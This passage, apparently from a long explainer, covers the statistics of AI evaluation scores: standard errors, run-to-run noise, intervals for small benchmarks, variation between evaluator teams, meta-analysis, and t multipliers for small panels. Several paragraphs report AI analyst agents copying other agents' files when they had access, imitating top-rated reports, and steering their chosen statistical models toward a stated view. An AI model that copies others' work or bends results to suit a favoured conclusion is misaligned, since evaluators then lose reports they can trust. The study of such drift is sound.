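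A team that runs the test once doesn't need to add anything for run-to-run variation. The two variances sum to 1/4, which equals p(1 − p) for a score of 50 percent, so the pass-or-fail formula already includes both. But a team with ten runs must average the marks for each item and then apply the general formula to the 198 averages. If it treated its 1,980 answers as independent items, it would report a standard error of 1.1 points, half the correct value.

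Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, because this changes the system under test and may not reduce the uncertainty anyway. On a true-or-false test, the model would always give the answer it favours, even if only slightly, so it would get each item either always right or always wrong. In the example above, the variance between items would rise from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run would be no more precise than before, and repeated runs would no longer help. For multiple-choice tests that a model answers without reasoning first, he suggests using the probability it assigns to the correct option as the mark, which removes run-to-run variation without changing the model's behaviour.

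When teams use the same items, chance can make their scores differ only through run-to-run variation, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for judging whether two teams' scores differ because of their methods.

### Twenty-three runs of one agent

Agents' scores can vary more from run to run because an early choice can change everything that follows. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one agent 23 times on the same 95 tasks from LiveMCPBench, which tests how well agents use large collections of tools. They changed nothing between runs, but the scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

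A range of 18.9 points is about what to expect from 23 scores with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, because the highest and lowest of 23 values from a normal distribution are usually nearly four standard deviations apart. The standard deviation is more useful than the range, and it is surprisingly large. For 95 tasks and a score of 69.4 percent, the pass-or-fail formula gives a standard error of 4.7 points, which is supposed to include variation from both the choice of tasks and repeated runs. The tasks here never changed, so the 5.4 points came from run-to-run variation alone.

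If tasks passed or failed independently, the standard deviation between runs could reach 4.7 points only if every task were equally hard for the agent. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the expected standard deviation is lower. Chance may explain some of the excess, because a standard deviation estimated from 23 runs is uncertain by about 0.8 points. Something may also have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool that was temporarily unavailable. The tasks within a run would then not be independent, and a team that ran the test once would report an interval of about ±9 points, which would still be too narrow.

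Some of the variation comes from the marking. For each task, the benchmark's default software uses a language model to write a list of key points, then uses a model to judge the agent's work against them. The software repeats both steps in every run, so the agent could do the same work twice and be judged against different criteria. The 23 runs mix this variation with changes in what the agent did. Marking the same transcripts repeatedly would separate the two, but Vaghasiya and colleagues did not do this.

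In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Microsoft researchers Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) separated the variation between sets of answers from the variation in marking. They collected three sets of answers from each of three chat systems to 120 questions about business documents, and a panel of three AI judges marked each set three times. The standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.45 points between sets of answers and 0.15 to 0.18 points between markings of the same answers. Money was therefore better spent on collecting new answers than on marking old ones again.

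These figures are far smaller than LiveMCPBench's 5.4 points, and differences in design probably explain much of the gap. The judges checked 5,414 claims against a fixed list, while each LiveMCPBench run is scored from 95 pass-or-fail verdicts, with new criteria every time.

Shaik and colleagues report 95 percent intervals of ±0.6 to ±1.1 points. They calculated these from the three sets of answers alone, so the intervals show how much the score would change if someone asked the same 120 questions again, but not how much it would change with different questions of the same kind. If a system's scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess, the standard error from the choice of questions would be 20/√120 = 1.8 points, and a 95 percent interval that included it would be at least ±3.6 points.

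### A fixed benchmark and questions like it

In the table for 198 items, the middle column is for what Keller and colleagues call generalised accuracy, and the right-hand column is for benchmark accuracy. In their report from NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), they argue that evaluators often give a single accuracy figure without saying which of the two they mean.

The distinction has little effect on the score but a large effect on the interval. CAISI compared several methods for calculating the interval on GPQA Diamond. The simplest, the general formula above, gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the interval is much too wide because it includes uncertainty about which items the benchmark contains, and those are fixed. A valid interval for benchmark accuracy needs only the run-to-run variance, so the team has to run at least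 some items more than once to estimate it.

CAISI also recommends a regression approach, the generalised linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its usual form, the model gives each system an ability and each item a difficulty, and relates them to the chance p of a correct answer:

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the ability and difficulty are. Difficulties usually follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. A system with an ability of 1.4 has an 80 percent chance on an item of average difficulty, 60 percent on an item one unit harder, and 92 percent on one a unit easier. The analyst averages these chances over the distribution of difficulties to get the system's generalised accuracy. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, this average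 is about 76 percent, which is below 80 because harder items lower the chance by more than easier items raise it.

The statistical model can also account for groups of items. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), which compares versions of Google's Gemini, gives a separate difficulty to each of 428 items and to each of their nine subtests.

On GPQA Diamond, all the methods produced similar estimates of generalised accuracy for the systems CAISI compared. The simple average had the widest intervals, averaging over several runs per item made them narrower, and the regression model made them narrower still. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution. CAISI says the regression gives better intervals when the regression model is well specified, and that analysts can check some of the assumptions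 against the data. A team with a single system and one run per item has much less data for checking those assumptions than CAISI, which had 22 models.

The estimated difficulties are useful in themselves. Chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This may be because people and models have trouble with different things, or because the labels were never accurate. A question that strong models fail unexpectedly often may have a wrong answer key.

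The same statistical model splits the variance into differences between questions and differences between runs on the same question. A set of AI models averaged roughly 83 percent on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. One task asked about small tables of data and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models' performance on the table task varied less between runs on the same question but more between questions. Repeated runs would therefore improve precision more on the logic task, while new questions would improve it more on the table task.

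### The dispute over small benchmarks

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, a multiplier that relies on the central limit theorem. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators should stop using this method for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Small benchmarks are increasingly common because difficult, expert-written items are expensive. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

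The method fails most visibly when scores are at or near 0 or 100 percent. If a system gets all 15 problems in a maths competition right, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though 15 correct answers can't show that the system never makes mistakes. At 18 out of 20, the interval runs from 77 to 103 percent, which is above the highest possible score.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested how often the intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and repeated the experiment five times. With 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time. With fewer items, they contained it less often. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the team's own results, also performed poorly.

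For a single score with independent items, they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising, and it uses the standard error that each of those accuracies would imply. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n)

The alternative is a Bayesian credible interval, which starts by assuming that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After k correct answers out of n, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95 percent of it. For 15 out of 15, the Wilson interval runs from 79.6 to 100 percent and the Bayesian interval from 79.4 to 99.8 percent. For 18 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 70 to 97 percent.

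Uncertainty is harder to estimate when items are grouped. In simulations with few items, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave confidence intervals with correct coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups did. This agrees with Qiu's finding that the clustered method needs a reasonable number of groups.

The other side of the dispute comes mostly from Miller, who recommends the central limit theorem for any evaluation with a large number of questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. The two papers disagree less than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method works with thousands of items, and they say there is no exact number below which it is always wrong. They argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a benchmark is large enough, while the alternatives take a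 line or two of code and do no worse on large benchmarks.

The reliability of the usual interval depends on the score as well as the number of items. Many of the simulated systems have true accuracies near 0 or 100 percent, where the usual interval is least reliable. A system with a true accuracy of 98 percent scores 100 out of 100 about 13 percent of the time, and the usual interval then has zero width and excludes the true accuracy. At a true accuracy of 50 percent, the usual interval for 100 items covers the truth 94 percent of the time, close enough to the intended 95 percent that the difference matters little. For a score of 80 percent on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the usual interval is 74.4 to 85.6 percent and the Wilson interval is 73.9 to 85.0 percent.

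Bayesian intervals depend on the starting assumption. Bowyer and colleagues simulated systems that were mostly good or mostly bad but still assumed that all accuracies were equally plausible, and coverage generally remained at least as good as with the usual method. The case for switching to Bayesian intervals is therefore strong for a test of 20 or 50 items, or for any score close to 0 or 100 percent. On a benchmark of several hundred independent items with a middling score, the choice of formula changes the limits by about half a point, far less than ignoring groups of related items can.

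### What another team would have done differently

Every formula so far treats the team's prompt, settings, software and marking as fixed. The standard error therefore doesn't account for mistakes in them or for differences from what another team would choose.

Marking errors can bias a score in ways that its standard error does not measure. Three experts checked the official verdicts on the 95 LiveMCPBench tasks for Vaghasiya and colleagues and disagreed with 29 of them. Some errors of this kind recur in every run. In a task from another benchmark, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the marking program accepts only answers that contain "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights, so the correct answer fails every time. A team that reads the transcripts and repairs the answer key will report a higher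 score than a team that does not.

The 2024 joint pilot shows how large such differences can be. Singapore's first GSM8K score had a standard error of 0.8 points and a 95 percent interval of 88.3 to 91.5, and the corrected score was nearly five points above the top of that interval. On SQuAD 2.0, where no team had to correct an error, the British and American scores differed by more than twenty times the standard error of either. Thousands more questions would have narrowed each institute's confidence interval without bringing the two scores closer. The between-team standard deviation, tau, describes this disagreement, and estimating it requires scores from more than one team.

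## Estimating the standard error across teams

The spread of several teams' scores gives a standard error for their average, but that standard error covers only some of the ways the average can be wrong. The gaps are easier to see with the parts of a team's score written out:

score of team k = μ + b + tₖ + eₖ

Here μ (mu) is the mean score the system would get from all competent teams on all items of this kind. The term b is the error due to the particular items, and it has no subscript k because teams that use the same items share it. The team effect tₖ covers everything team k does differently from other teams, from the prompt to the marking. Team effects average zero over the pool of teams, and their standard deviation is τ (tau). The run noise eₖ is the part of the score that would change if the same team ran the same test again, and its standard deviation is σ.

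Mistakes that every team makes, such as trusting the same faulty answer key, have no separate term. They are included in μ, the average score that competent teams would report, which may differ from what the system can do.

Subtracting one team's score from another's removes both μ and b:

score₁ − score₂ = (t₁ − t₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The spread between teams therefore comes only from team effects and run noise. If these are independent, the squared standard deviation of the scores, s², is an estimate of τ² + σ². The average of K teams contains K independent team effects and K independent doses of run noise, and averaging divides their variance by K. The variance of the average is thus (τ² + σ²)/K, which s²/K estimates, and the standard error is

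s/√K

This formula converted system A's standard deviation of 2.74 into a standard error of 1.22 points. It does not require separate values for τ and σ.

### Shared items and separate items

Averaging does nothing to b, since the average of five copies of the same number is that number. The formula s/√K is therefore right for the question of what the average team would get on these items. For new items of the same kind, the item-sampling error has to go back in:

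standard error for new items = √(item-sampling error² + s²/K)

Suppose the five teams all used the same 400 items. With an average score of 72 percent, the pass-or-fail formula gives an item-sampling error of √(0.72 × 0.28/400), or 2.24 points. The total standard error is √(2.24² + 1.22²) = 2.56 points, about twice the 1.22 points estimated from the spread between teams alone.

(This is slightly too cautious, because the pass-or-fail formula already includes some run noise and s includes it again. If run noise were 1 point, the item-sampling error alone would be 2.0 and the total 2.35. Teams with repeated runs can make this correction.)

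If each team draws its own 400 items instead, each has its own b. The item errors then add to the spread between teams, so s/√K includes them along with the other errors. The standard deviation across System A's teams would typically be about √(2.74² + 2.24²) = 3.54 points, and the standard error would be 3.54/√5 = 1.58. The teams' scores would differ more, but their average would be a better estimate of the underlying skill because together they would have used 2,000 items.

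| Teams | Items per team | Standard error, same items for all | Standard error, separate items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 2.56 points | 1.58 points |
| 20 | 400 | 2.33 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1.28 | 0.66 |

When all teams use the same items, quadrupling the number of items reduces the standard error much more than quadrupling the number of teams. When each team uses different items, quadrupling the teams helps more, because each new team also adds new items. Partly overlapping sets fall in between. If each pair of the five teams shares 40 percent of their 400 items, the standard error is 2.03.

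A panel that wants to estimate tau should still give every team the same items, so that chance differences between item samples don't add to the spread in the teams' scores. If the panel mainly wants a precise score and has enough items, it should divide them among the teams.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Laboratories have long had to separate differences between teams from noise within each team. In an interlaboratory test, or round robin, several laboratories measure the same material, usually more than once. Repeatability is the variation when one laboratory repeats a measurement under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the variation when different laboratories measure the same thing. Laboratories usually use analysis of variance to split the total variation into differences between laboratories and noise within each one.

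Suppose each of the five teams that evaluated system A ran the evaluation twice on the same items, and each of the five scores used so far was the average of one team's two runs.

| Team | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 69 | 68 |
| 2 | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| 3 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| 4 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 5 | 76 | 74 | 75 |

For two runs, the variance is half the squared difference between them. That gives 2, 2, 2, 0 and 2 for the five teams, an average of 1.6, so the repeatability standard deviation is √1.6 = 1.26 points. The variance of the five averages is 7.5, but this still contains some run noise, namely 1.6/2 = 0.8. What remains is due to the teams:

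τ² = 7.5 − 0.8 = 6.7, so τ = 2.59 points

The reproducibility standard deviation, for single runs by different teams, combines the between-team and run-to-run variances and equals √(6.7 + 1.6) = 2.88 points. Some engineers use "reproducibility" for the between-team part alone. If the subtraction gives a negative number, analysts set tau to zero, which means run noise alone could explain the spread.

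The standard error of the average is still 1.22. Treating the ten runs as ten independent scores would give 0.87, which is too small because two runs by the same team aren't independent.

Five teams give only a rough idea of how much teams vary. If team averages follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 2.74 points from five teams is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1.6 to 7.9. One remedy is to pool estimates from several evaluations. One pair of scores for the same system on the same items gives a very poor estimate of the variance, but the average estimate over twenty such pairs is much steadier. Reuel and colleagues found that most published scores have no second score to compare with, so a pooled tau from similar evaluations may be the only one available. It is worth checking that the evaluations really are similar, since a tau from multiple-choice tests will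 probably be too small for agents.

*Repeatability* and *reproducibility* can differ a lot when AI models do the grading. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, compares ten runs of one grader with the scores of three different graders. For a single sample, the standard deviation was 0.04 to 0.05 between runs (repeatability) and 0.10 to 0.22 between graders (reproducibility), depending on the metric. One grader's average score for faithfulness to the source text was 0.898, and another's was 0.823. A team that repeated its grading ten times would get very stable scores, but they could still differ a lot from those of a team with a different grader.

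Analysts often use restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead of the subtraction above because it handles missing runs and unequal group sizes better. In a balanced design, the two methods normally agree. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) relies on this in a study where seven language models each scored the same texts. On average, only 34.4 percent of the variation in a score came from differences between the texts. The rest came from some models scoring higher or lower overall, or scoring particular texts differently.

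### Meta-analysis when the data are shared

Often each team publishes only a score and its standard error. Medical researchers have the same problem when they pool clinical trials, and they use random-effects meta-analysis. This method assumes that the true effect varies between trials with standard deviation tau, and that each trial's estimate also has sampling error.

The first step is to ask whether the estimates differ by more than their standard errors predict. Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances from the weighted average, each divided by the square of that estimate's standard error:

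Q = Σ (scoreₖ − weighted average)²/SEₖ²

If tau were zero, Q would be about K − 1 on average. A common estimator by DerSimonian and Laird turns the excess into a value for tau. With weights wₖ = 1/SEₖ²,

τ² = (Q − (K − 1))/(Σwₖ − Σwₖ²/Σwₖ)

or zero if this is negative. When all the standard errors are equal, the formula reduces to τ² = s² − SE², the observed variance minus the part that sampling error should have caused.

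When evaluator teams share their items, the standard error to subtract is only the run noise in each team's average. For system A, this is √0.8 = 0.89 points. Q is then 37.5, where 4 would be expected by chance, and tau is 2.59, the same as from the analysis of variance. The ordinary standard error is 2.24 points for each team, but most of that is item-sampling error, which the teams share and which therefore doesn't make their scores differ. Using it would lower Q to about 6.0, which is not statistically significant (p is about 0.2), and tau to 1.6.

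The pooled standard error is also wrong. When the teams' standard errors are equal, ordinary meta-analysis gives √((SE² + τ²)/K). For system A this is √((5.0 + 2.5)/5) = 1.22 points, which is again s/√K. This would be correct for new items if the teams had used separate item sets, but they all used the same set, so the correct figure is 2.56 points.

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, deal with this problem in studies where many teams analyse one dataset. Ordinary meta-analysis treats each analysis as new data, so with enough copies of the same analysis the interval would shrink to a point. Their remedy is to give each of K analyses a weight of 1/K, so that the dataset counts only once. In practice, this multiplies each sampling variance by K. The pooled variance becomes (K × SE² + τ²)/K, and the standard error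 is

√(SE² + τ²/K)

For system A, with τ = 2.59, this is 2.53 points, slightly below 2.56 because the two formulas handle run noise differently.

The correction can widen an interval enough to change the conclusion. In one example, 29 teams used records of 146,028 encounters between footballers and referees to test whether darker-skinned players received more red cards. Ordinary meta-analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.27, with an interval of 1.20 to 1.35. The corrected estimate was 1.24, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.39, which is nearly twice as wide on the logarithmic scale but still above 1. Another example combined the results of 1,667 ways of analysing one survey on teenagers' technology use and well-being. The ordinary interval for the association ran from −0.011 to −0.009, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a tiny harm. The corrected interval ran from −0.03 to 0.01, which includes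 zero.

Bartoš and colleagues still estimate tau with the ordinary method because each team adds its own information about how analyses differ. That seems too lenient when teams share data, for the reason system A illustrates. In their third example, on marital status and heart disease, the estimates ranged from 1.10 to 1.16 and tau was estimated at 0.00. The differences were small, but chance in sampling the patients is a poor explanation for them because every analysis used the same data. Evaluators who adopt the method should estimate tau from repeated runs where they can. The choice has little effect on the pooled score, but a forecast of the next team's score depends heavily on tau.

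### Nonstandard errors

Few AI evaluations have enough independent teams to show how tau compares with sampling error, so a finance study is a better example. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, gave 164 research teams the same 17 years of trading data on a European share-index future and asked them to test the same six hypotheses. They call the variation between teams a "nonstandard error" because there is no standard way to do the analysis.

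One hypothesis was that market efficiency had not changed over time. The teams had to choose how to measure efficiency, how often to sample prices and which values to drop as outliers. Their median estimate was a fall of 1.1 percent a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. The median reported standard error was 2.5 points, and sampling error of that size would make the middle half span 3.4 points. The choice of method mattered about twice as much as sampling error, and the teams underestimated the effect of that choice.

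Menkveld and colleagues measure the spread by the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the estimates, because a few extreme estimates can dominate a standard deviation. This precaution was justified because the middle 80 percent of estimates spanned 27.3 points, about four times the interquartile range, compared with about twice in a normal distribution. Five evaluator teams are too few for a useful interquartile range, so a panel of that size has to examine any outlying score individually.

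A benchmark usually leaves teams fewer decisions than a question about market efficiency, because the items and often the marking are fixed. In the finance study, results varied less across teams for hypotheses that required fewer decisions, such as one about market share. The two-to-one ratio is therefore a poor guide to a multiple-choice test, but it may be a better guide to questions like "how much could this agent help an attacker?", where each team has to decide what to measure.

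In 2026, several groups repeated this kind of study with AI agents as the analysts, which costs far less than using people. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses on ten years of American share-trading data, for $1,558. The finance study with human analysts took about 27 years of people's time. The agents also disagreed, with interquartile ranges from 0.4 to 10.7 percentage points a year. For trading volume, whether agents measured it in dollars or in shares explained 95 percent of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was at most 0.25 points.

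Team effects that come from different definitions fall into separate groups instead of following a bell curve. An average over two such groups doesn't estimate the score under either definition, and its standard error depends mostly on how many agents happened to pick each one. Evaluators who find such a split should report the groups separately.

Poor work explains only part of the disagreement. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets and had another AI model check each run for serious errors. Of these, 3,303 passed, but on one dataset the results differed in the direction of the effect even among passing runs. The instructions also affected the results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the analyst was explicitly encouraged to look for a positive result than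 when it was told the hypothesis was implausible. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that a stated belief can affect agents' results without any such encouragement. They told agents to hold a view for or against immigration and then asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposite views got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged later, partly because they tried different models and partly because they chose final models that suited their views. The final gap was 72 percent as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. For 31 of 40 sampled reports across four topics, a majority of expert reviewers found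 no major error.

An evaluator who keeps adjusting a scaffold until the result looks plausible could drift in the same way, although these studies didn't test that. They suggest that reading a team's final report is a weak check on its method. The AI studies may understate human variation. Gao and Xiao's agents explored fewer methods than human teams do, and in Miao and colleagues' study, 13.5 percent of the human analyses fell in the most extreme 5 percent of the range the researchers mapped with agents.

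### Splitting the variation into its causes

Tau combines the effects of prompts, graders, scaffolds and everything else teams choose for themselves. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, provides a way to estimate these effects separately. In a school examination, for example, it can be used to estimate how much pupils, questions and examiners each contribute to the variation in marks. In an AI evaluation, the sources of variation can include items, prompts, graders and repeated runs. A fully crossed study uses every prompt and every grader on every item, so that their effects can be separated.

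The estimates then predict how precise a different design would be. If a test averages over n items, v prompts, g graders and r runs, a simplified formula is

variance of the score = items/n + prompts/v + graders/g + (items × graders)/(n × g) + runs/(n × v × g × r)

where each word stands for the variance from that source in a single mark. The term "graders" covers general severity or leniency, and "items × graders" covers disagreements about particular answers. The table uses invented variances for marks of 0 or 100, with one run throughout.

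| Source | Variance in a single mark | 400 items, 1 prompt, 1 grader | 1,600 items, 1 prompt, 1 grader | 400 items, 2 prompts, 3 graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,600 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Prompts | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Graders | 9 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| Items × graders | 400 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Runs | 100 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Standard error of the score | | 4.3 points | 3.8 points | 3.1 points |

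Differences between graders make up less than half a percent of the variance in a single mark. They make up half the variance in the average over 400 items, because averaging over items divides the item variance by 400 but leaves the grader variance unchanged. Here, adding two graders and one prompt reduces the standard error more than adding 1,200 items.

Published percentages therefore need careful reading. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes only about 3 percent of the variance in agent results to differences between the models, a share that stays nearly the same when any one of 54 models is left out. Agent leaderboards can still be useful, because averaging over many tasks removes much of the other variance, though not the effect of a scaffold that every task shares. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows how the shares can change. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, differences between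 scenarios were the largest source of variance in single marks, but the graders' general severity accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in the benchmark score at the default setting.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to several tasks. In one, three AI graders judged whether 141 responses were safe, using five prompts, three temperatures and eight repetitions, for 50,760 calls in total. Disagreement between graders about particular responses made up 43.9 percent of the variance, while prompt wording and temperature contributed less than 5 percent each. Using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using the full set of combinations would reduce it by only another 3 percent at 120 times the cost.

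These shares depend on the statistical model as well as the data. The 43.9 percent share becomes 87 percent with a logistic model. The five prompts were all rewordings by a single AI model, so Messing treats the prompt effect as a lower bound. *Brittlebench* (2026), which splits variance into items, prompts and runs, treats its own prompt component as an upper bound.

Messing also reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the usual standard error was 57 percent too small. The larger standard error used for comparison includes variation from the choice of which AI system to test, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty of one system's score. For each of the three systems separately, the usual 95 percent intervals still covered the average over prompts 93 percent of the time, because rewording the prompt made little difference to two of the systems' scores.

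Some graders are harsh on one system and generous to another, and adding items also doesn't remove this source of error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine AI graders mark 42 systems and calculated how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between systems. With a single grader and unlimited MT-Bench items, real differences accounted for 60 percent of the variation, or 80 percent if the grader came from the six current models in the panel. To get above 80 percent with 30 items, a team would need 25 graders like those in the full panel or five like the current ones.

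On the same prompts, using MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers reduced the number of graders needed from 18 to 3. When graders chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, a single grader was enough, although an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. Evaluator teams could similarly reduce tau by agreeing on a marking guide, which may help a small panel more than recruiting another member.

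One team can use the same approach to estimate part of tau by running several prompts and graders. It will miss the effect of choices it didn't think to vary, so its study can't fully replace a second team's.

### When teams are not independent

Everything so far assumes that the teams' errors are independent. This assumption fails when teams share code, a grader or a model provider, or when they adjust their work towards a published score. The average then contains less independent evidence than it would with the same number of independent teams, and s is smaller because the teams' scores agree more closely.

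Suppose any two team effects have a correlation of ρ. Ignoring run noise, the spread between the teams then shows only a share 1 − ρ of the true variance, while the variance of their average is τ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. The true standard error is larger than s/√K by a factor of

√((1 + (K − 1)ρ)/(1 − ρ))

For five teams, even a correlation of 0.2 requires multiplying the standard error by 1.5. The table shows this correction for system A, whose observed standard deviation is 2.74.

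| Correlation between teams | Equivalent number of independent teams | Standard error, these items | Standard error, new items (400 shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.22 points | 2.56 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.00 | 3.75 |

The scores alone can't show which row applies, because five similar scores may come from five good independent tests or from one test that five teams copied.

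Two teams that use the same grader would agree closely even if that grader was too lenient. *CARE-MH* (2026), which reruns published mental-health benchmarks, reproduced one benchmark's original results almost exactly when it used the original grader. On another benchmark, newer graders from the same companies gave consistently lower scores to the same answers. Different graders can also be related. Anand compared graders from several model families and found that they disagreed about twice as much across families as within them, after adjusting for how each used the scale. Five graders from one company are therefore a weaker check on each other than five from different companies. If they all share a bias, averaging their scores doesn't remove it, as Messing points out.

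A shared provider can pass the same faults to every team that uses it, such as answers cut off by an undisclosed token limit. It can also hide run noise by returning stored responses to repeated requests. Anand's requests went through a service that did this, and at first 99.8 percent of the repeated gradings were identical copies. Without response identifiers, the copies would have made the graders look almost perfectly consistent.

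The strongest evidence about target scores comes from Gao and Xiao's AI agents. In early trials, agents that could reach each other's files copied them, so the researchers had to isolate each agent. Later, written reviews by other AI models barely changed the spread of the agents' results. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports then reduced the spread sharply, mostly because the agents imitated the reports. A developer's published score could similarly narrow the spread among evaluators if they stop checking their work once they match it, though people may well resist that temptation better than the agents did.

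Teams may agree more closely after discussion because some have corrected mistakes. This presumably happened among Menkveld and colleagues' finance teams, where peer feedback also narrowed the spread, and teams with more reproducible work or better reviews tended to disagree less. Corrected mistakes and imitation both make s smaller, but only the corrections make the average more accurate. A panel can distinguish the two by recording each team's score before anyone sees the others, then publishing the original and revised scores with the reason for each change.

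Where the overlap is known, a simple adjustment is to count teams that share a set-up as one. Suppose the teams that reported 71, 72 and 74 for system A all ran the same code with the same settings. Their average is 72.3, which leaves three independent scores of 68, 72.3 and 75. The standard deviation is 3.53 and the standard error is 3.53/√3 = 2.04 points, compared with 1.22 for five separate teams. This adjustment overcorrects if the three teams shared only a small part of their method, but it gives a useful upper figure to compare with the usual standard error.

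As a further check, chemists can send every laboratory a reference material of known composition. No AI system has a known true score, but teams can at least test their graders on answers that experts have marked, and their scaffolds on tasks with a known working solution. These tests can reveal a fault shared by every team, which would otherwise be part of μ and go undetected however many teams took part.

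## Building a 95 percent interval from a few teams

The usual multiplier of 1.96 is appropriate when the standard deviation across evaluator teams is already known. Analysts normally have to estimate it from the panel's few scores. Those scores sometimes fall close together by luck, which makes the standard error too small. The interval can then miss the true mean even though the average is only slightly off.

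William Sealy Gosset published the correction in 1908 under the pen name "Student". He worked at the Guinness brewery in Dublin, where a set of barley measurements might have only three samples. His t distribution describes how far the mean of a few normally distributed values lies from the true mean, measured in estimated standard errors. It has longer tails than the normal distribution because the estimated standard error is sometimes too small. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which for a panel is the number of teams minus one.

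The t multipliers below come from a table by NIST (2015). The other columns follow from the assumption that team scores are normally distributed.

| Teams | t multiplier | Half-width of the interval, in standard deviations | How often ±1.96 standard errors covers the true mean | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 | 70 percent | 0.45 to 32 |
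| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 | 81 percent | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.6 | 86 percent | 0.6 to 3.7 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 | 88 percent | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 | 92 percent | 0.7 to 1.8 |

The last column gives a 95 percent interval for the standard deviation itself. This interval is wide when there are few teams, which is why the multipliers are so large. If three teams' scores have a standard deviation of 2.74 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 17, because three scores can fall close together by chance.

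The half-width column is useful for planning. For a given standard deviation, going from three teams to five halves the interval, because the multiplier falls and the divisor √K grows. Going from five to ten cuts the five-team interval by only about 40 percent, so the tenth team narrows it much less than the fourth or fifth.

### The five-team example

For the five scores of system A (68, 71, 72, 74 and 75), the mean is 72 and the standard error 1.22 points. The t multiplier for five teams is 2.78:

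72 ± 2.78 × 1.22 = 72 ± 3.4, or 68.6 to 75.4

The earlier interval of ±2.4, which uses the multiplier 1.96, would be correct only if the evaluators knew from long experience that team scores on tests like this one have a standard deviation of 2.74 points.

An interval for new items of the same kind also has to include the item-sampling error. With 400 shared items that error is 2.24 points, and the total standard error is 2.56. Only the team part rests on five values, so the full multiplier of 2.78 would be too large. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives a compromise. If the item-sampling error counts as known, then

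effective degrees of freedom = (total variance)²/(team variance²/(K − 1)) = 6.54²/(1.5²/4) = 76

and the multiplier for 76 degrees of freedom is 1.99. The interval is 72 ± 5.1.

The prediction interval for a sixth team's score on the same items needs the full multiplier of 2.78:

2.78 × √(2.74² + 1.22²) = 2.78 × 3.0 = 8.3

The forecast interval for a sixth team's score runs from 63.7 to 80.3, or ±8.3. It assumes that the team runs the test twice, because each of the five scores was the average of two runs. For a team that runs it once, the interval would be about ±8.7. If the sixth team drew 400 items of its own, the interval would be roughly ±9.

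| Interval for system A | What it answers |
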